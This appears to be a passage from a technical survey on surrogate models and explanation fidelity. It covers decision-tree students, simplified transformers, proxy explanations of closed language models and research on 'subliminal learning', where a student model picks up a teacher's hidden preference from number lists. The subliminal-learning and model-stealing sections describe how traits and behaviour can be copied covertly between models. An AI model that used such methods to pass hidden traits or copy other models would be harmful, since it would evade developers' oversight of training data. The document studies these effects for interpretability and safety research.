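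An honest analyst can end up with a misleading student by chance. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) copied neural networks by querying them, then made 5,000 slightly different versions of each copy by randomly switching off a few of its units. On an income task, fidelity mostly stayed above 85%. When they switched off no more than 3% of the units, the version that differed most from the original copy changed the prediction for 8% to 10% of people. Between 20% and 74% of people got a different prediction from at least one version, though that share partly reflects the number of versions. Measured gaps between racial groups also varied between versions. Switching off units may not produce the same variation as separate training runs, so these percentages are only a rough guide to how much honestly trained students vary.

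### A summary of behaviour or an account of mechanism

A faithful student is still useful because it can accurately summarise the teacher's behaviour on a population, even if it doesn't describe the mechanism that produces that behaviour. The bail student without race and gender reproduced 98.2% of the teacher's predictions, so a court could have used it to estimate how many and what kinds of defendants the teacher would classify as risky. In the example with equal features, "the teacher outputs 1 for people with x₁ of at least zero" is true of everyone in the population, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the teacher uses x₁.

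*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* defends approximate explanations as long as users know where they differ from the original model. An analyst can list the predictions on which student and teacher disagree, but a fidelity score doesn't show where they use features differently. Even at 100% fidelity, their use of features can differ completely. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be strictly faithful, so they propose judging faithfulness by degree, for particular models or regions of the input space. Their proposal is sensible, but a fidelity score can't measure that degree of faithfulness.

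A student that matches its teacher on every possible input must rely on the same features, because changing one feature has the same effect in both models. The inputs must include every combination of feature values, even those that never occur. Vidal and Ferry distinguish exact equality over a whole domain of inputs from fidelity on a finite sample. The exact trees that reproduce a random forest match it on every possible input, but their pruned versions don't. Even exactly equal models can differ in their internal steps, such as the order of the tests in the mammogram trees.

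Someone who wants to learn about borrowers also needs to justify drawing conclusions about them from the network. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that an accurate model and a faithful explanation of it can't establish how a phenomenon works, however good both are. People judge the model by whether its predictions match outcomes, and the explanation by whether it matches the model. Neither check tests what causes the outcomes. Oh and Jin conclude that the combination can suggest how something might work, but that even this needs outside support, such as established theory or an experiment. Their argument is stronger when the explanation is a student known only to have high fidelity, because nobody has yet shown that the student is faithful in Oh and Jin's sense.

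For the bank, the same tree could lead people to make several claims, each of which needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The network refuses most applicants who have missed a payment and have debts above 20% of income. | High agreement between tree and network on new applicants of this kind |
| The network would have approved this applicant if she had not missed a payment. | The network's output when only that feature changes |
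| The network does not use gender. | Unchanged outputs whenever only gender changes, across all the inputs the claim covers |
| The network considers missed payments before debts. | Evidence about its internal calculations |
| Missing a payment makes people more likely to default. | Evidence about borrowers from outside the network |

The tree's 92% fidelity is directly relevant only to the first claim, and the analyst would still have to check agreement within that group of applicants. To test the second and third claims, the analyst has to query the network on altered applications, because the features in question may always vary together in ordinary ones.

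## Does a proxy that matches on familiar inputs still match on new ones?

Suppose the bank's network refuses everyone who applies through one broker. A large student copies the network perfectly, except that it approves the broker's clients. If 1 application in 10,000 comes through the broker, the student's fidelity is 99.99%. A test of 5,000 random applications has a 61% chance (0.9999 to the power of 5,000) of including none of the broker's clients, in which case the measured fidelity is 100%. If the test includes one, the score is 99.98%, which few analysts would investigate. The analyst needs about 30,000 applications for a 95% chance of including at least one of the broker's clients.

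Now suppose the bank signs an agreement with the broker, and 1 application in 5 comes from its clients. Fidelity falls to 80%, although neither model has changed. The earlier score didn't show this difference because it was an average. It was correct for *in-distribution* inputs, meaning inputs like those used to fit or test the student, but it put no limit on how often the models could disagree on *out-of-distribution* inputs, which may have been rare or absent before.

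### A network that matches brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in a setting simple enough to explain the failures. They trained a small *transformer*, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 200,000 strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and at most 10 open at once. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

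Transformers use *attention* to get information from earlier in a string. Each position has two lists of numbers, a query and a key. The network compares a position's query with the keys of the positions so far and gives most weight to the best matches. In the trained two-layer network, the first layer appeared to count how many brackets were open at each position (the depth), and the second used the depth to find the correct opening bracket.

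Friedman and colleagues made proxies by simplifying the second layer's attention in three ways:

- They reduced each query and key from 32 dimensions to a few, keeping the directions that accounted for most of the variation in 1,000 training strings.
- They sorted the queries and keys from those strings into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of the nearest cluster.
- They made attention all-or-nothing, so that the best-matching position got all the weight. This change doesn't depend on any data.

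The rest of the network stayed the same, so these proxies are simplified versions of the network and were not trained on its predictions. The researchers compared each proxy with the original on three kinds of test string. Two strings have the same structure if they open and close brackets in the same order, regardless of bracket type. For example, "{()}" and "(())" have the same structure.

| Test strings | Original network | Reduced and clustered proxies | All-or-nothing proxy |
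|---|---|---|---|
| Structures seen in training | Almost always right | Close match | Close match |
| New structures | Almost always right | Often differ from the network | Close match |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% right | Often differ from the network | Slightly more accurate than the network |

With four dimensions, the proxy matched nearly 100% of the network's predictions on seen structures. On new structures, it made many mistakes that the network didn't make, so anyone who relied on it would have underestimated how well the network generalises. The all-or-nothing proxy made the network seem to generalise better on deep strings than it did.

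On new structures, the reduced and clustered proxies often attended to a position that was wrong by a multiple of two. A bracket and its partner always have an even number of brackets between them, and the network's queries and keys strongly encoded whether a depth was odd or even. The proxies kept this information but represented the exact depth less precisely. The eight-dimensional proxy also failed at depths of 11 and 12, where the original network often succeeded.

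But the test on seen structures was easier than an ordinary fidelity test. Brackets can be arranged in so many ways that almost every fresh string from the training distribution has a new structure. The strings with seen structures were also short, with at most 30 symbols, which probably made them easier to match. When Friedman and colleagues tested a random sample from the training distribution, the results were nearly identical to those for long strings with new structures. An analyst running an ordinary fidelity test would therefore have seen the reduced and clustered proxies fail. The all-or-nothing proxy is more worrying, because it would have passed that test and still been wrong about deeper strings.

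### Computer code and simple commands

In the second experiment, Friedman and colleagues trained larger transformers to predict the next character of a computer program. They trained them on Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep, then tested them on more deeply nested Java functions and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. Each model had four layers with four attention *heads*, which are separate attention components. The researchers reduced the dimensions of one head at a time and, for the characters the original model predicted correctly, counted how often the prediction stayed the same.

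The proxies matched the original more often on Java than on the other languages. The difference was statistically significant at every level of simplification, although it is based on only three trained models. Deeper Java functions showed no visible gap. The researchers suggest that in code written by people, other parts of the text also indicate which bracket comes next, so the model depends less on any one head.

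The gap also depended on what the model had to predict. It was small for spaces and Java's reserved words, which the model can often predict from nearby characters, and larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the function. For these repeated names, reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered the match to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages. This head seemed to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next, which requires precise attention. An overall match rate would have mixed these predictions with thousands of easy ones.

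A third task was to translate instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands. The proxies matched the model as well as before when the test put a familiar verb into new combinations, but there was a small, consistent gap between the proxies and the model when the test required longer sequences than those in training. Earlier research suggests that the model represented the verb in the new combinations much like other verbs, so a simplification fitted to those verbs would have covered it too.

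### Small components that decide unusual cases

Reducing dimensions keeps the directions in which a network's activations vary most, on the assumption that these matter most to its output. But a direction that hardly varies in familiar data can still affect the output a great deal. Suppose a layer has two activations, u and v. On familiar inputs, u is +1 or −1 equally often, and v is 1 for one input in a hundred and 0 otherwise, independently of u. The network approves an input when u − 3v is above zero. Since v accounts for only about 1% of the variance, an analyst might drop it and use a proxy that approves an input when u is above zero. The proxy differs from the network only when u and v are both 1, which is 0.5% of familiar inputs. If v is 1 for every new input and u is still +1 half the time, the two disagree on half of the new inputs.

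*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) found a similar imbalance in trained networks. In one experiment, a network was trained to compute two features of 32 yes-or-no inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were "yes". The network learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in its last hidden layer. Keeping only the two directions with the most variance left accuracy on the easy feature perfect but reduced accuracy on the hard one to chance. Accuracy on the hard feature recovered only when at least four directions were kept.

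The network used the hard feature no less than the easy one, even though the hard feature accounted for less of the variance. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along one feature's direction, they could reverse the network's answer for that feature without affecting its answer for the other, and the hard feature needed a smaller shift. In another experiment, features present in 10% of the training data accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. A simplified model is therefore most likely to lose rare and complicated features, and the network's answers on new inputs may depend on them.

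This tendency has exceptions. In one type of image network, shape accounted for the most variance, although colour was easier to learn, and some training methods removed or slightly reversed the bias. Lampinen and colleagues also offer their result only as a possible explanation for the bracket findings. For deeper strings, Friedman and colleagues suggest a related cause. The network may have used extra directions to represent depths above ten, and a simplification calculated from shallower strings would have dropped those directions.

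### What carries over to trained students

A decision tree has no attention to simplify, but it can fail for the same reason. Analysts choose both kinds of proxy because they do well on a sample, and a proxy can do well while leaving out something that rarely affects the model's outputs on that sample. In the broker example, testing for the broker would barely improve a tree's fit, so a small tree would leave it out. Similarly, a student can rely on the wrong one of two correlated features and still match the model until the correlation breaks.

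The bracket results can't be used to predict how badly a tree or a linear model will do on new inputs, because a simplified transformer keeps most of the original's machinery and may continue to work in ways that they can't. A student's predictions outside the familiar range depend on its form. Suppose a teacher's score rises by one point per thousand of income up to 50,000 and then stays flat. A linear student fitted to incomes below 50,000 matches the teacher exactly there, but at 100,000 its score is 50 points too high. A tree would return a constant and might come closer by luck. Real shifts in the inputs don't always reduce fidelity. The fidelity of Eshbaugh's linear student of house prices fell by more than half in the poorest districts but held steady in the richest.

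Students also have an advantage, because the analyst can include unusual inputs in the distillation set. The bank could compare the two models' decisions on each month's applications, and would soon notice the broker's clients once they became common. Until then, the analyst would have to think of testing them.

### Fitting a student to the worst nearby case

If the analyst doesn't know what will change, one option is to train the student against many possible changes. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, replace the ordinary training objective with

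E[ max ℓ(t(x + δ), s(x + δ)) ], with x drawn from P.

The maximum is over every allowed change δ to the input. The change to each feature is limited, and so is the total change across all features, so only a few features can change by a large amount. The student therefore has to match the teacher both at each training input and at the worst point nearby. When the student is a linear model, the algorithm estimates the worst change from the slope of the loss. When the student is a set of if-then rules, the algorithm draws several random changes and uses the worst.

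This objective limits how differently the two models can respond to a change in a single feature. Suppose ℓ is the absolute difference between numerical outputs, and the average worst-case difference is at most ε. If one feature changes by an allowed amount, the student's response differs from the teacher's by at most 2ε on average, because their outputs differ by at most ε on average both before and after the change. For example, suppose ε = 0.03 and a small increase in debts lowers the network's approval probability by 0.10 for everyone. The same increase lowers the student's by between 0.04 and 0.16 on average. Ordinary fidelity gives no such guarantee. The limit applies only to changes of the size used in training, and it is useful only if ε is small.

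Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method, called ROPE, on records from two state courts, two school districts and two Californian counties. They fitted students to a five-layer network's predictions in one place and measured agreement in the other. LIME and SHAP supplied several local linear models, which the researchers combined into a global explanation. MUSE is an existing method that builds sets of rules. Each entry gives fidelity where the student was fitted, followed by fidelity in the other place:

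| Student | Bail | On-time graduation | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 79% → 64% | 68% → 57% | 81% → 69% |
| SHAP | 76% → 66% | 67% → 59% | 83% → 68% |
| MUSE | 75% → 59% | 66% → 51% | 79% → 61% |
| ROPE, one linear model | 61% → 59% | 57% → 57% | 70% → 68% |
| ROPE, one rule set | 64% → 61% | 65% → 63% | 73% → 69% |
| ROPE, several linear models | 79% → 74% | 70% → 69% | 82% → 76% |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 82% → 77% | 73% → 71% | 84% → 78% |

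Fidelity fell by 0% to 7% of its starting value for ROPE and by 12% to 23% for the other methods. But ROPE's single linear model, which lost only two points on the bail data, still matched the network less often in the second state than LIME did. The ROPE versions with several models did best in both states. They fit a separate model to each cluster of similar people, and the comparison doesn't include the same clustered models trained with the ordinary objective, so some of their advantage may come from the clustering.

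The researchers also used a logistic regression as the teacher, so that they could compare its weights with those of students fitted to data from the other state. The distance between the two sets of weights was 2.69 for ROPE's single linear model, which was trained to be robust, compared with 4.37 for LIME and 4.28 for SHAP. An exact copy, with a distance of zero, was possible in principle because teacher and student had the same form.

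Small changes to a few features also don't cover every shift. If the network treats an applicant differently only when five unusual facts occur together, a student's training data may never include that case if it changes only two of them. Vidal and Ferry describe another option, a hybrid model with a readable component for one region of the input space and the black box for the rest. The readable component replaces the black box in its region, so it doesn't need to match a teacher.

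A proxy designed for new inputs may be tested on familiar ones instead. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a substitute for a network that classifies graphs, such as diagrams of linked items. The paper extends the substitute to graphs whose links have different weights, then compares its predictions and explanations with the original's on unweighted graphs. Agreement there is evidence that the two match on familiar graphs, but it doesn't establish that they match on weighted ones.

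### Repairing a proxy after the inputs change

Once new inputs arrive, the analyst can refit the proxy to them. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this for *sparse dictionaries*, which approximate a layer's activations by adding up a few directions from a large learned collection. The paper shows that a change of input can rotate the main directions the network uses away from those the dictionary covers. Its method uses about 2,000 sets of activations from the new inputs, without labels, to rotate the dictionary toward the new directions and then refit it.

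When GPT-2 Small, an early language model, was given prompts designed to provoke false statements, replacing its real activations with the old dictionary's approximation changed its prediction loss by 0.047. The repaired dictionary reduced this change to 0.001. On the much larger Llama-3.1-8B, the change fell only from 0.065 to 0.060.

In one check, rotation alone aligned the dictionary perfectly with the new main directions, but a score for how strongly the dictionary's top 32 features affected the model's output fell from 0.74 to 0.44. The score rose to 0.96 only after the refit. An analyst who looked only at the alignment would have accepted the worse dictionary. The repair also needs activations from the new inputs, so it can't protect against a change nobody has seen yet.

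### Predicting behaviour before the new inputs arrive

Different rules can fit the same familiar inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings made of one type of bracket. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could classify them all correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting.

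Every model was right on at least 99% of familiar strings, so any two agreed on at least 98%. The researchers then tested strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but aren't properly nested. One group of models accepted nearly all of these strings and another rejected most. A third, smaller group classified the new strings by their first bracket alone. That rule would have failed on half of the negative examples in training, so these models must have used a different rule on familiar strings. Judged by agreement on familiar strings, the usual test, any of the 270 models would have been an excellent proxy for any other, but many pairs would have given opposite answers on the new strings.

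Li and colleagues could often predict a model's rule from its attention on familiar strings. Models with heads that tracked where the nesting broke down were more likely to reject the new strings. Yet some of these heads actually reduced rejections, since models that had them rejected more of the new strings when the researchers evened out the attention. The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). A small effect on familiar inputs is therefore poor evidence that a component won't matter on new ones.

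The prediction worked because Li and colleagues had hundreds of similar models from which to learn what each attention pattern meant, whereas the bank has one network. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from single language models on five tasks. The study checked whether internal features that interventions had already linked to correct answers still played the same role after a change such as replacing a dollar sign with a lira sign. Its best method predicted whether the model's answer would be right with an average AUC 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. The method can warn that the model is about to make a mistake, but it doesn't identify which one, and someone must first work out part of the model's mechanism.

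## How well do proxies explain large language models?

Suppose the bank also rents a language model from another company to read the letters applicants attach to their forms. The analyst can send the model any text, but gets back only text or, at best, the probabilities of a few likely *tokens* (words or parts of words). The company doesn't share the model's weights or activations. Many widely used language models are offered this way, so outsiders can't use methods that depend on a model's internals.

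The analyst could fit a simple student to the model's responses, as she did for the loan network. Or she could study an open language model, whose weights anyone can download, and assume that the closed one behaves similarly. The open model would be a proxy but not a student.

### Students fitted to altered prompts

Unlike an application form, a prompt has no fixed list of features, so most simple students of language models are local. The analyst splits one prompt into words or sentences and hides random subsets of them, as LIME does with the segments of an image. But a linear student can't express how "not" reverses the effect of "good".

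Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, fit a student that includes such interactions. If S is the set of visible parts, the student's output is

f(S) = Σ F(T) · (−1)^|S ∩ T|,

where the sum runs over groups of parts T, and |S ∩ T| is the number of parts in T that are visible. Each term is a parity with its own weight, F(T). If the student uses only groups of one part, it is linear. A prompt with 100 parts has 2¹⁰⁰ possible groups, so the method has to find the few that matter:

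1. Hide random subsets of the prompt and query the language model on each version.
2. Fit boosted trees to the outputs. These are small trees grown in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it.
3. Convert the trees into the formula above and keep the largest terms.

Boosted trees grow greedily, so they could miss two words that matter only in combination. Results from Butler and colleagues suggest that this is uncommon. In film reviews and image captions, when a group of parts had a large effect, over 80% of the groups made by removing one part also had a large effect. The trees can therefore usually find a larger group by building on smaller ones.

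On 1,000 new masked versions of each prompt, the student's R² was on average 15% to 25% higher than that of a sparse linear student. An earlier method, *SPEX* (2025), needs about 20,000 queries to find interactions among up to five parts of a 100-part prompt. ProxySPEX matched its fidelity with about a tenth as many queries, but explaining one output still takes many. The largest budget in the experiments comes to about 5,300 queries for a 100-sentence prompt and 37,000 for a 512-word review. The language models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, and querying a large commercial model this many times would cost much more.

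Another limitation is that the R² measures fidelity on badly damaged text. Random masks hide about half of a prompt, so nearly every masked version of a 256-word review keeps between 100 and 156 words. A student could fit these versions well and still be wrong about how small changes to the complete review affect the output. In another test, which started from the complete prompt, removing the words ProxySPEX selected changed the output over 20% more than removing those the linear student selected. The ProxySPEX student is also hard to read, since it needed about 200 terms to keep its full fidelity.

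### Turning a judge's decisions into rules

A global student needs features that apply to every prompt. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) used short concepts written by a language model as these features. They studied Granite Guardian and Llama Guard, two language models that label requests as harmful or harmless.

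For each request, GloVE uses a separate language model to propose concepts that support either label. LIME finds the words that most affected the judge's decision, and another prompt to a language model removes any concept those words don't support. For example, when one judge wrongly labelled a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful, the resulting rule was roughly "harmful because of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, despite the culinary context". GloVE then groups similar concepts from many requests under more general names and keeps a name only if the original concepts imply it.

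GloVE's rules matched Granite Guardian on 71% to 98% of requests, depending on the data set. On all seven sets, they did at least as well as an older method that fits a list of rules to individual words. For Llama Guard, the older method was often better. On moderation data from OpenAI, for example, it matched 68% of the time and GloVE 57%. The highest scores are hard to interpret. GloVE matched both judges on at least 97% of HarmBench, but HarmBench consists of harmful requests, so a student that called everything harmful might do equally well.

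The rules are easy to read but harder to apply than a test such as "debts exceed 20% of income". Two people applying the same rule could disagree about whether a request has a "culinary context". In a user study, the explanations improved people's understanding of the judge only marginally.

### Querying a cheaper model instead

LIME typically queries a model on about 1,000 altered versions of each prompt, so explaining 50 prompts takes about 50,000 queries. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) put the cost at over $100 for GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI, in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*. They instead fit the local student to a cheap open model's outputs and use that student to explain the expensive model.

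Before relying on the cheap model, they test it on up to 50 prompts from the same task. For each prompt they calculate

d = q_cheap − 0.9 · q_direct,

where q_cheap measures how well a student of the cheap model predicts the expensive model's outputs on altered prompts, and q_direct is the same measure for a student fitted to the expensive model itself. They accept the cheap model only if the average of d is above zero with 99% confidence. After that, they use its explanation for a prompt only if both models give the same answer.

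Proxy explanations that passed kept over 90% of the fidelity of direct explanations and cost 88.2% less. For GPT-4o, using LIME with the cheap model running locally cut the cost by a factor of 14 for judging the sentiment of sentences, but only 5.6 for exam questions.

The 90% figure is partly a result of the selection, since the test rejects cheap models that fall below it. It is also relative, so if a direct student has a fidelity of 0.60, a student of the cheap model passes with 0.54. But Liu and colleagues compare the student with the expensive model on altered prompts, which is stronger evidence than agreement on the original prompts alone. They also used the explanations to shorten prompts for GPT-4o without losing performance, but this only requires an explanation to identify text that the model can do without.

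### Do models that agree on answers rely on the same evidence?

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how well language models can stand in for one another, without fitting any student. They compared eleven models from four families:

- Llama 3.1-8B, Llama 3.1-70B, Llama 3.3-70B and Llama 4 Maverick
- Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters
- GPT-4o and GPT-4.1
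- Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

Most of the analysis uses BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each about a short passage. For every question, the researchers calculated the model's log-odds, log P(true) − log P(false), from the token probabilities that the interfaces returned. They then removed one sentence at a time from the prompt. If the log-odds are 3.0 for the full prompt and 0.5 without a certain sentence, that sentence's attribution is 2.5.

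*Prediction fidelity* is the squared correlation, r², between two models' log-odds over all the questions. *Attribution fidelity* is the r² between their attributions over all the removed sentences. Unlike the R² used for students, r² is not affected by differences of scale, so it is 1 even if one model's log-odds are always double the other's.

Across the 55 pairs of models, the median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and the median attribution fidelity was 0.451. Attribution fidelity was lower than prediction fidelity in every pair. When an open model was the proxy for a closed one, the medians were 0.669 for predictions and 0.404 for attributions. Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B matched best, with 0.956 for predictions and 0.826 for attributions. When the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, the median attribution fidelity fell to 0.168.

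Random variation between runs can't explain these low figures, because it would still have allowed an attribution fidelity of at least 0.913 for any pair. But some of the agreement on attributions comes from the structure of the prompt. Removing the question pulls every model away from its answer, whatever the question is. When the researchers shuffled attributions among segments with the same role, position and answers, 0.175 of the 0.451 remained. For passage sentences alone, the median was 0.404 and the same shuffling left only 0.017, so agreement on those sentences depends on what they say.

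### Separating the questions by their true answer

These results seem to show that language models agree about answers more than about the evidence for them. But the prediction figure is inflated, because it combines questions whose true answer is "true" with questions whose true answer is "false". Two fairly accurate models both give high log-odds to the first group and low log-odds to the second. This produces a strong correlation even if their log-odds are unrelated within each group. Attributions are differences between two log-odds for the same question, so most of this effect cancels out. The comparison changes when the groups are separate:

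| Questions | Median prediction fidelity | Median attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| True answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| True answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| True answer is "true", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| True answer is "false", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

When both models are right, they agree more about the effect of each sentence than about how confident to be. This reversal is partly due to selecting only questions that both models answer correctly, which leaves log-odds on one side of zero and so reduces their range. Even so, the table rules out the conclusion that models share answers but not evidence. Prediction fidelity over all questions is still useful for choosing a proxy, because pairs that ranked high on it also tended to rank high on attribution fidelity (a rank correlation of 0.94).

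Replacing the instructions at the start of the prompt gave a less encouraging result. On a harder task, judging whether one statement follows from another, the log-odds of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had an average r² of 0.84 under ten alternative sets of instructions. But the r² between the two models' changes in log-odds under the new instructions was only 0.095. So an analyst could not have used one model to predict how new instructions would change the other's answers, even though both come from the same company.

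### Attention as evidence

An analyst with two open models can also compare how they distribute their attention over the prompt. Chlenski and colleagues found a median r² of 0.904 between the average attention patterns of their open models, but one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions.

This comparison puts attention at some disadvantage because attention can't be negative, whereas a sentence can push the answer either way. When only the size of the attributions was considered, and not their direction, attention explained 20%. For passage sentences alone it explained 14%, while another internal measure, the change in the model's final internal state when a sentence was removed, explained 43%. An open model's internals can therefore help an analyst learn which sentences matter to another model, but attention reveals almost nothing about which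 answer those sentences favour. Removing sentences from the open model's input and watching its output is a better guide to direction, and it doesn't require access to the internals.

### When Qwen can stand in for GPT-4o

How well a proxy works varies widely between prompts, so Chlenski and colleagues looked for prompts on which Qwen 2.5-14B, the best open proxy for GPT-4o, could be trusted. They ranked the questions by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence in the passage. In the top third, the same sentence had the most influence on both models for 82% of questions, compared with 47% in the rest. Chance would give 29% in the top third, and choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question would give 63%.

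The ranking needs no queries to GPT-4o, and it also worked for the five other models that the researchers reached through an interface. In the top third of the ranking, the match was between 76% and 86% for all six models. Qwen's confidence could not replace the ranking, and Qwen and GPT-4o were in fact slightly less likely to share a top sentence on the questions where Qwen was most confident, because a model can be confident in an answer that doesn't depend on any single sentence.

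The method works mainly when Qwen answers "true". A passage often states in one sentence that something is the case, but a "false" answer may depend on what the passage leaves out, which removing a sentence can't reveal. Qwen is also a poor guide to mistakes it doesn't share. In its top third, when the other model was wrong and Qwen was right, the two models had the same top sentence for only 40% to 49% of questions. An auditor who wants to know why a closed model made an error may get little help from an open model that avoided it.

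The study leaves out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their interfaces provide no token probabilities. An analyst could estimate a probability by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers, but this is impractical when the model is confident. At log-odds of 10, the less likely answer appears about once in 22,000 attempts. Interfaces that return probabilities list only the most likely tokens, so in pairs involving GPT-4.1, the researchers could typically compare only 75% of the sentence removals. The missing cases were those where a model was most certain. The results also cover only tasks with a fixed set of answers, while most people use language models to write free text.

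### What training on a model's answers transfers

The analyst might try to make the open model a better proxy by training it on the closed model's answers. Ramesh and colleagues found that this can make a small model more accurate without making it reason as its teacher does. They compared the written reasoning of students and teachers with BLEU, a score for overlapping word sequences, and found that students with high accuracy did not reliably have high overlap. A student that takes the same steps in different words also gets a lower BLEU score, so a low score doesn't prove that the reasoning differs.

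Training can also transfer traits that seem to have nothing to do with the training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Instruct a teacher to love an animal, such as cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
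3. Train a student on the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues found this effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and Qwen 2.5-7B, but not when the teacher and student started from different weights.

They also gave a theoretical reason why a shared starting point should matter. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise it as a result about gradient descent, and a simplified version is short. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount d. For an input whose output has slopes g with respect to the weights, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about g · d. One training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's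 weights by

η (g · d) g,

where η is a small positive number. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is η (g · d)², which can't be negative. Whatever the input is about, the student moves towards the teacher or at right angles to the teacher's change, but never away from it. If the student starts from other weights, the difference between the outputs is no longer g · d and the argument fails.

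This explanation doesn't apply to the bank's decision tree, which has no weights in common with the network.

### Does the student need the same starting point?

Tang and colleagues tested the condition on small language models whose developers had released versions with different starting weights and training data. They counted a run as a success if the student's probability of naming the animal was higher than in every control student, trained on numbers from an unbiased model:

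| What teacher and student share | Successful runs | Median rise in probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

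Transfer can therefore occur without a shared starting point, but it is much weaker. Even with identical initial weights, changing the order of the training data reduced the median rise from 35.3 points to 6.0. Among OLMo models trained on different data, sharing the initial weights gave no advantage.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between model families. It tested three animals in both directions between OLMo and Qwen, and the largest rise was 1.3 percentage points. This doesn't clearly contradict Tang and colleagues, who found small effects in a minority of a very large number of runs.

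Capabilities can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters in words answered unrelated instructions. A student from the same base model got better at counting letters after training on those answers, but remained far below the teacher's 97.6% accuracy. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although it could reach 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

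### A fragile effect, or a common one?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a by-product of *low-rank adapters*, which are small learned corrections to a model's fixed weights. The *rank* limits how complex the correction can be. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student, trained under Qwen's default instructions, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with those instructions and 12.9% without them.

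Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the result about rank. Lower ranks need larger training steps, and when the researchers tuned the step size separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily as rank rose. With 25,800 lists of numbers from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But high-rank students also picked up the trait when the researchers penalised large changes to the weights, and training all the weights transferred it with far more data. Feng and colleagues suggest that all these conditions favour simple changes to the student, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simple way to reproduce its numbers.

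Some of the signal in the teacher's number lists can be a simple statistical pattern that a person reading them would be unlikely to notice. Tang and colleagues replaced each number in the lists with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo.

An analyst could train a student language model on a teacher model's answers and check the student for traits that the answers don't mention, but she can't assume that the teacher shares any trait she finds. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that students sometimes develop a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's, so a student that favours wolves might have had a teacher that favoured some other animal.

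## How can one test whether a student uses inputs as its teacher does?

The bank's analyst can compare the tree with the network in four ways:

- In a *held-out test*, she compares their predictions on real applications that she didn't use to fit the tree.
- In a *shuffling test*, she compares their predictions after breaking the correlations between features, for example by giving each applicant the income of another applicant picked at random.
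- In a *response test*, she changes one feature of an application and compares how each model's output changes.
- In a *swap test*, she changes something inside the network and checks whether its output changes as the tree would predict.

The held-out test requires only stored decisions. The shuffling and response tests require new queries, and the swap test requires access to the network's activations. Chlenski and colleagues use a similar hierarchy for language models and recommend choosing a test that suits the claim and the available access.

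| Test | What a mismatch shows | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out | The models differ on familiar inputs. | Whether they use the same features |
| Shuffling | They differ on unfamiliar combinations. | Features that seldom change a prediction |
| Response | They react differently to this change. | Other changes, and several changes at once |
| Swap | The matched parts have different effects. | Other parts, and other ways of matching them |

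### The two equal features again

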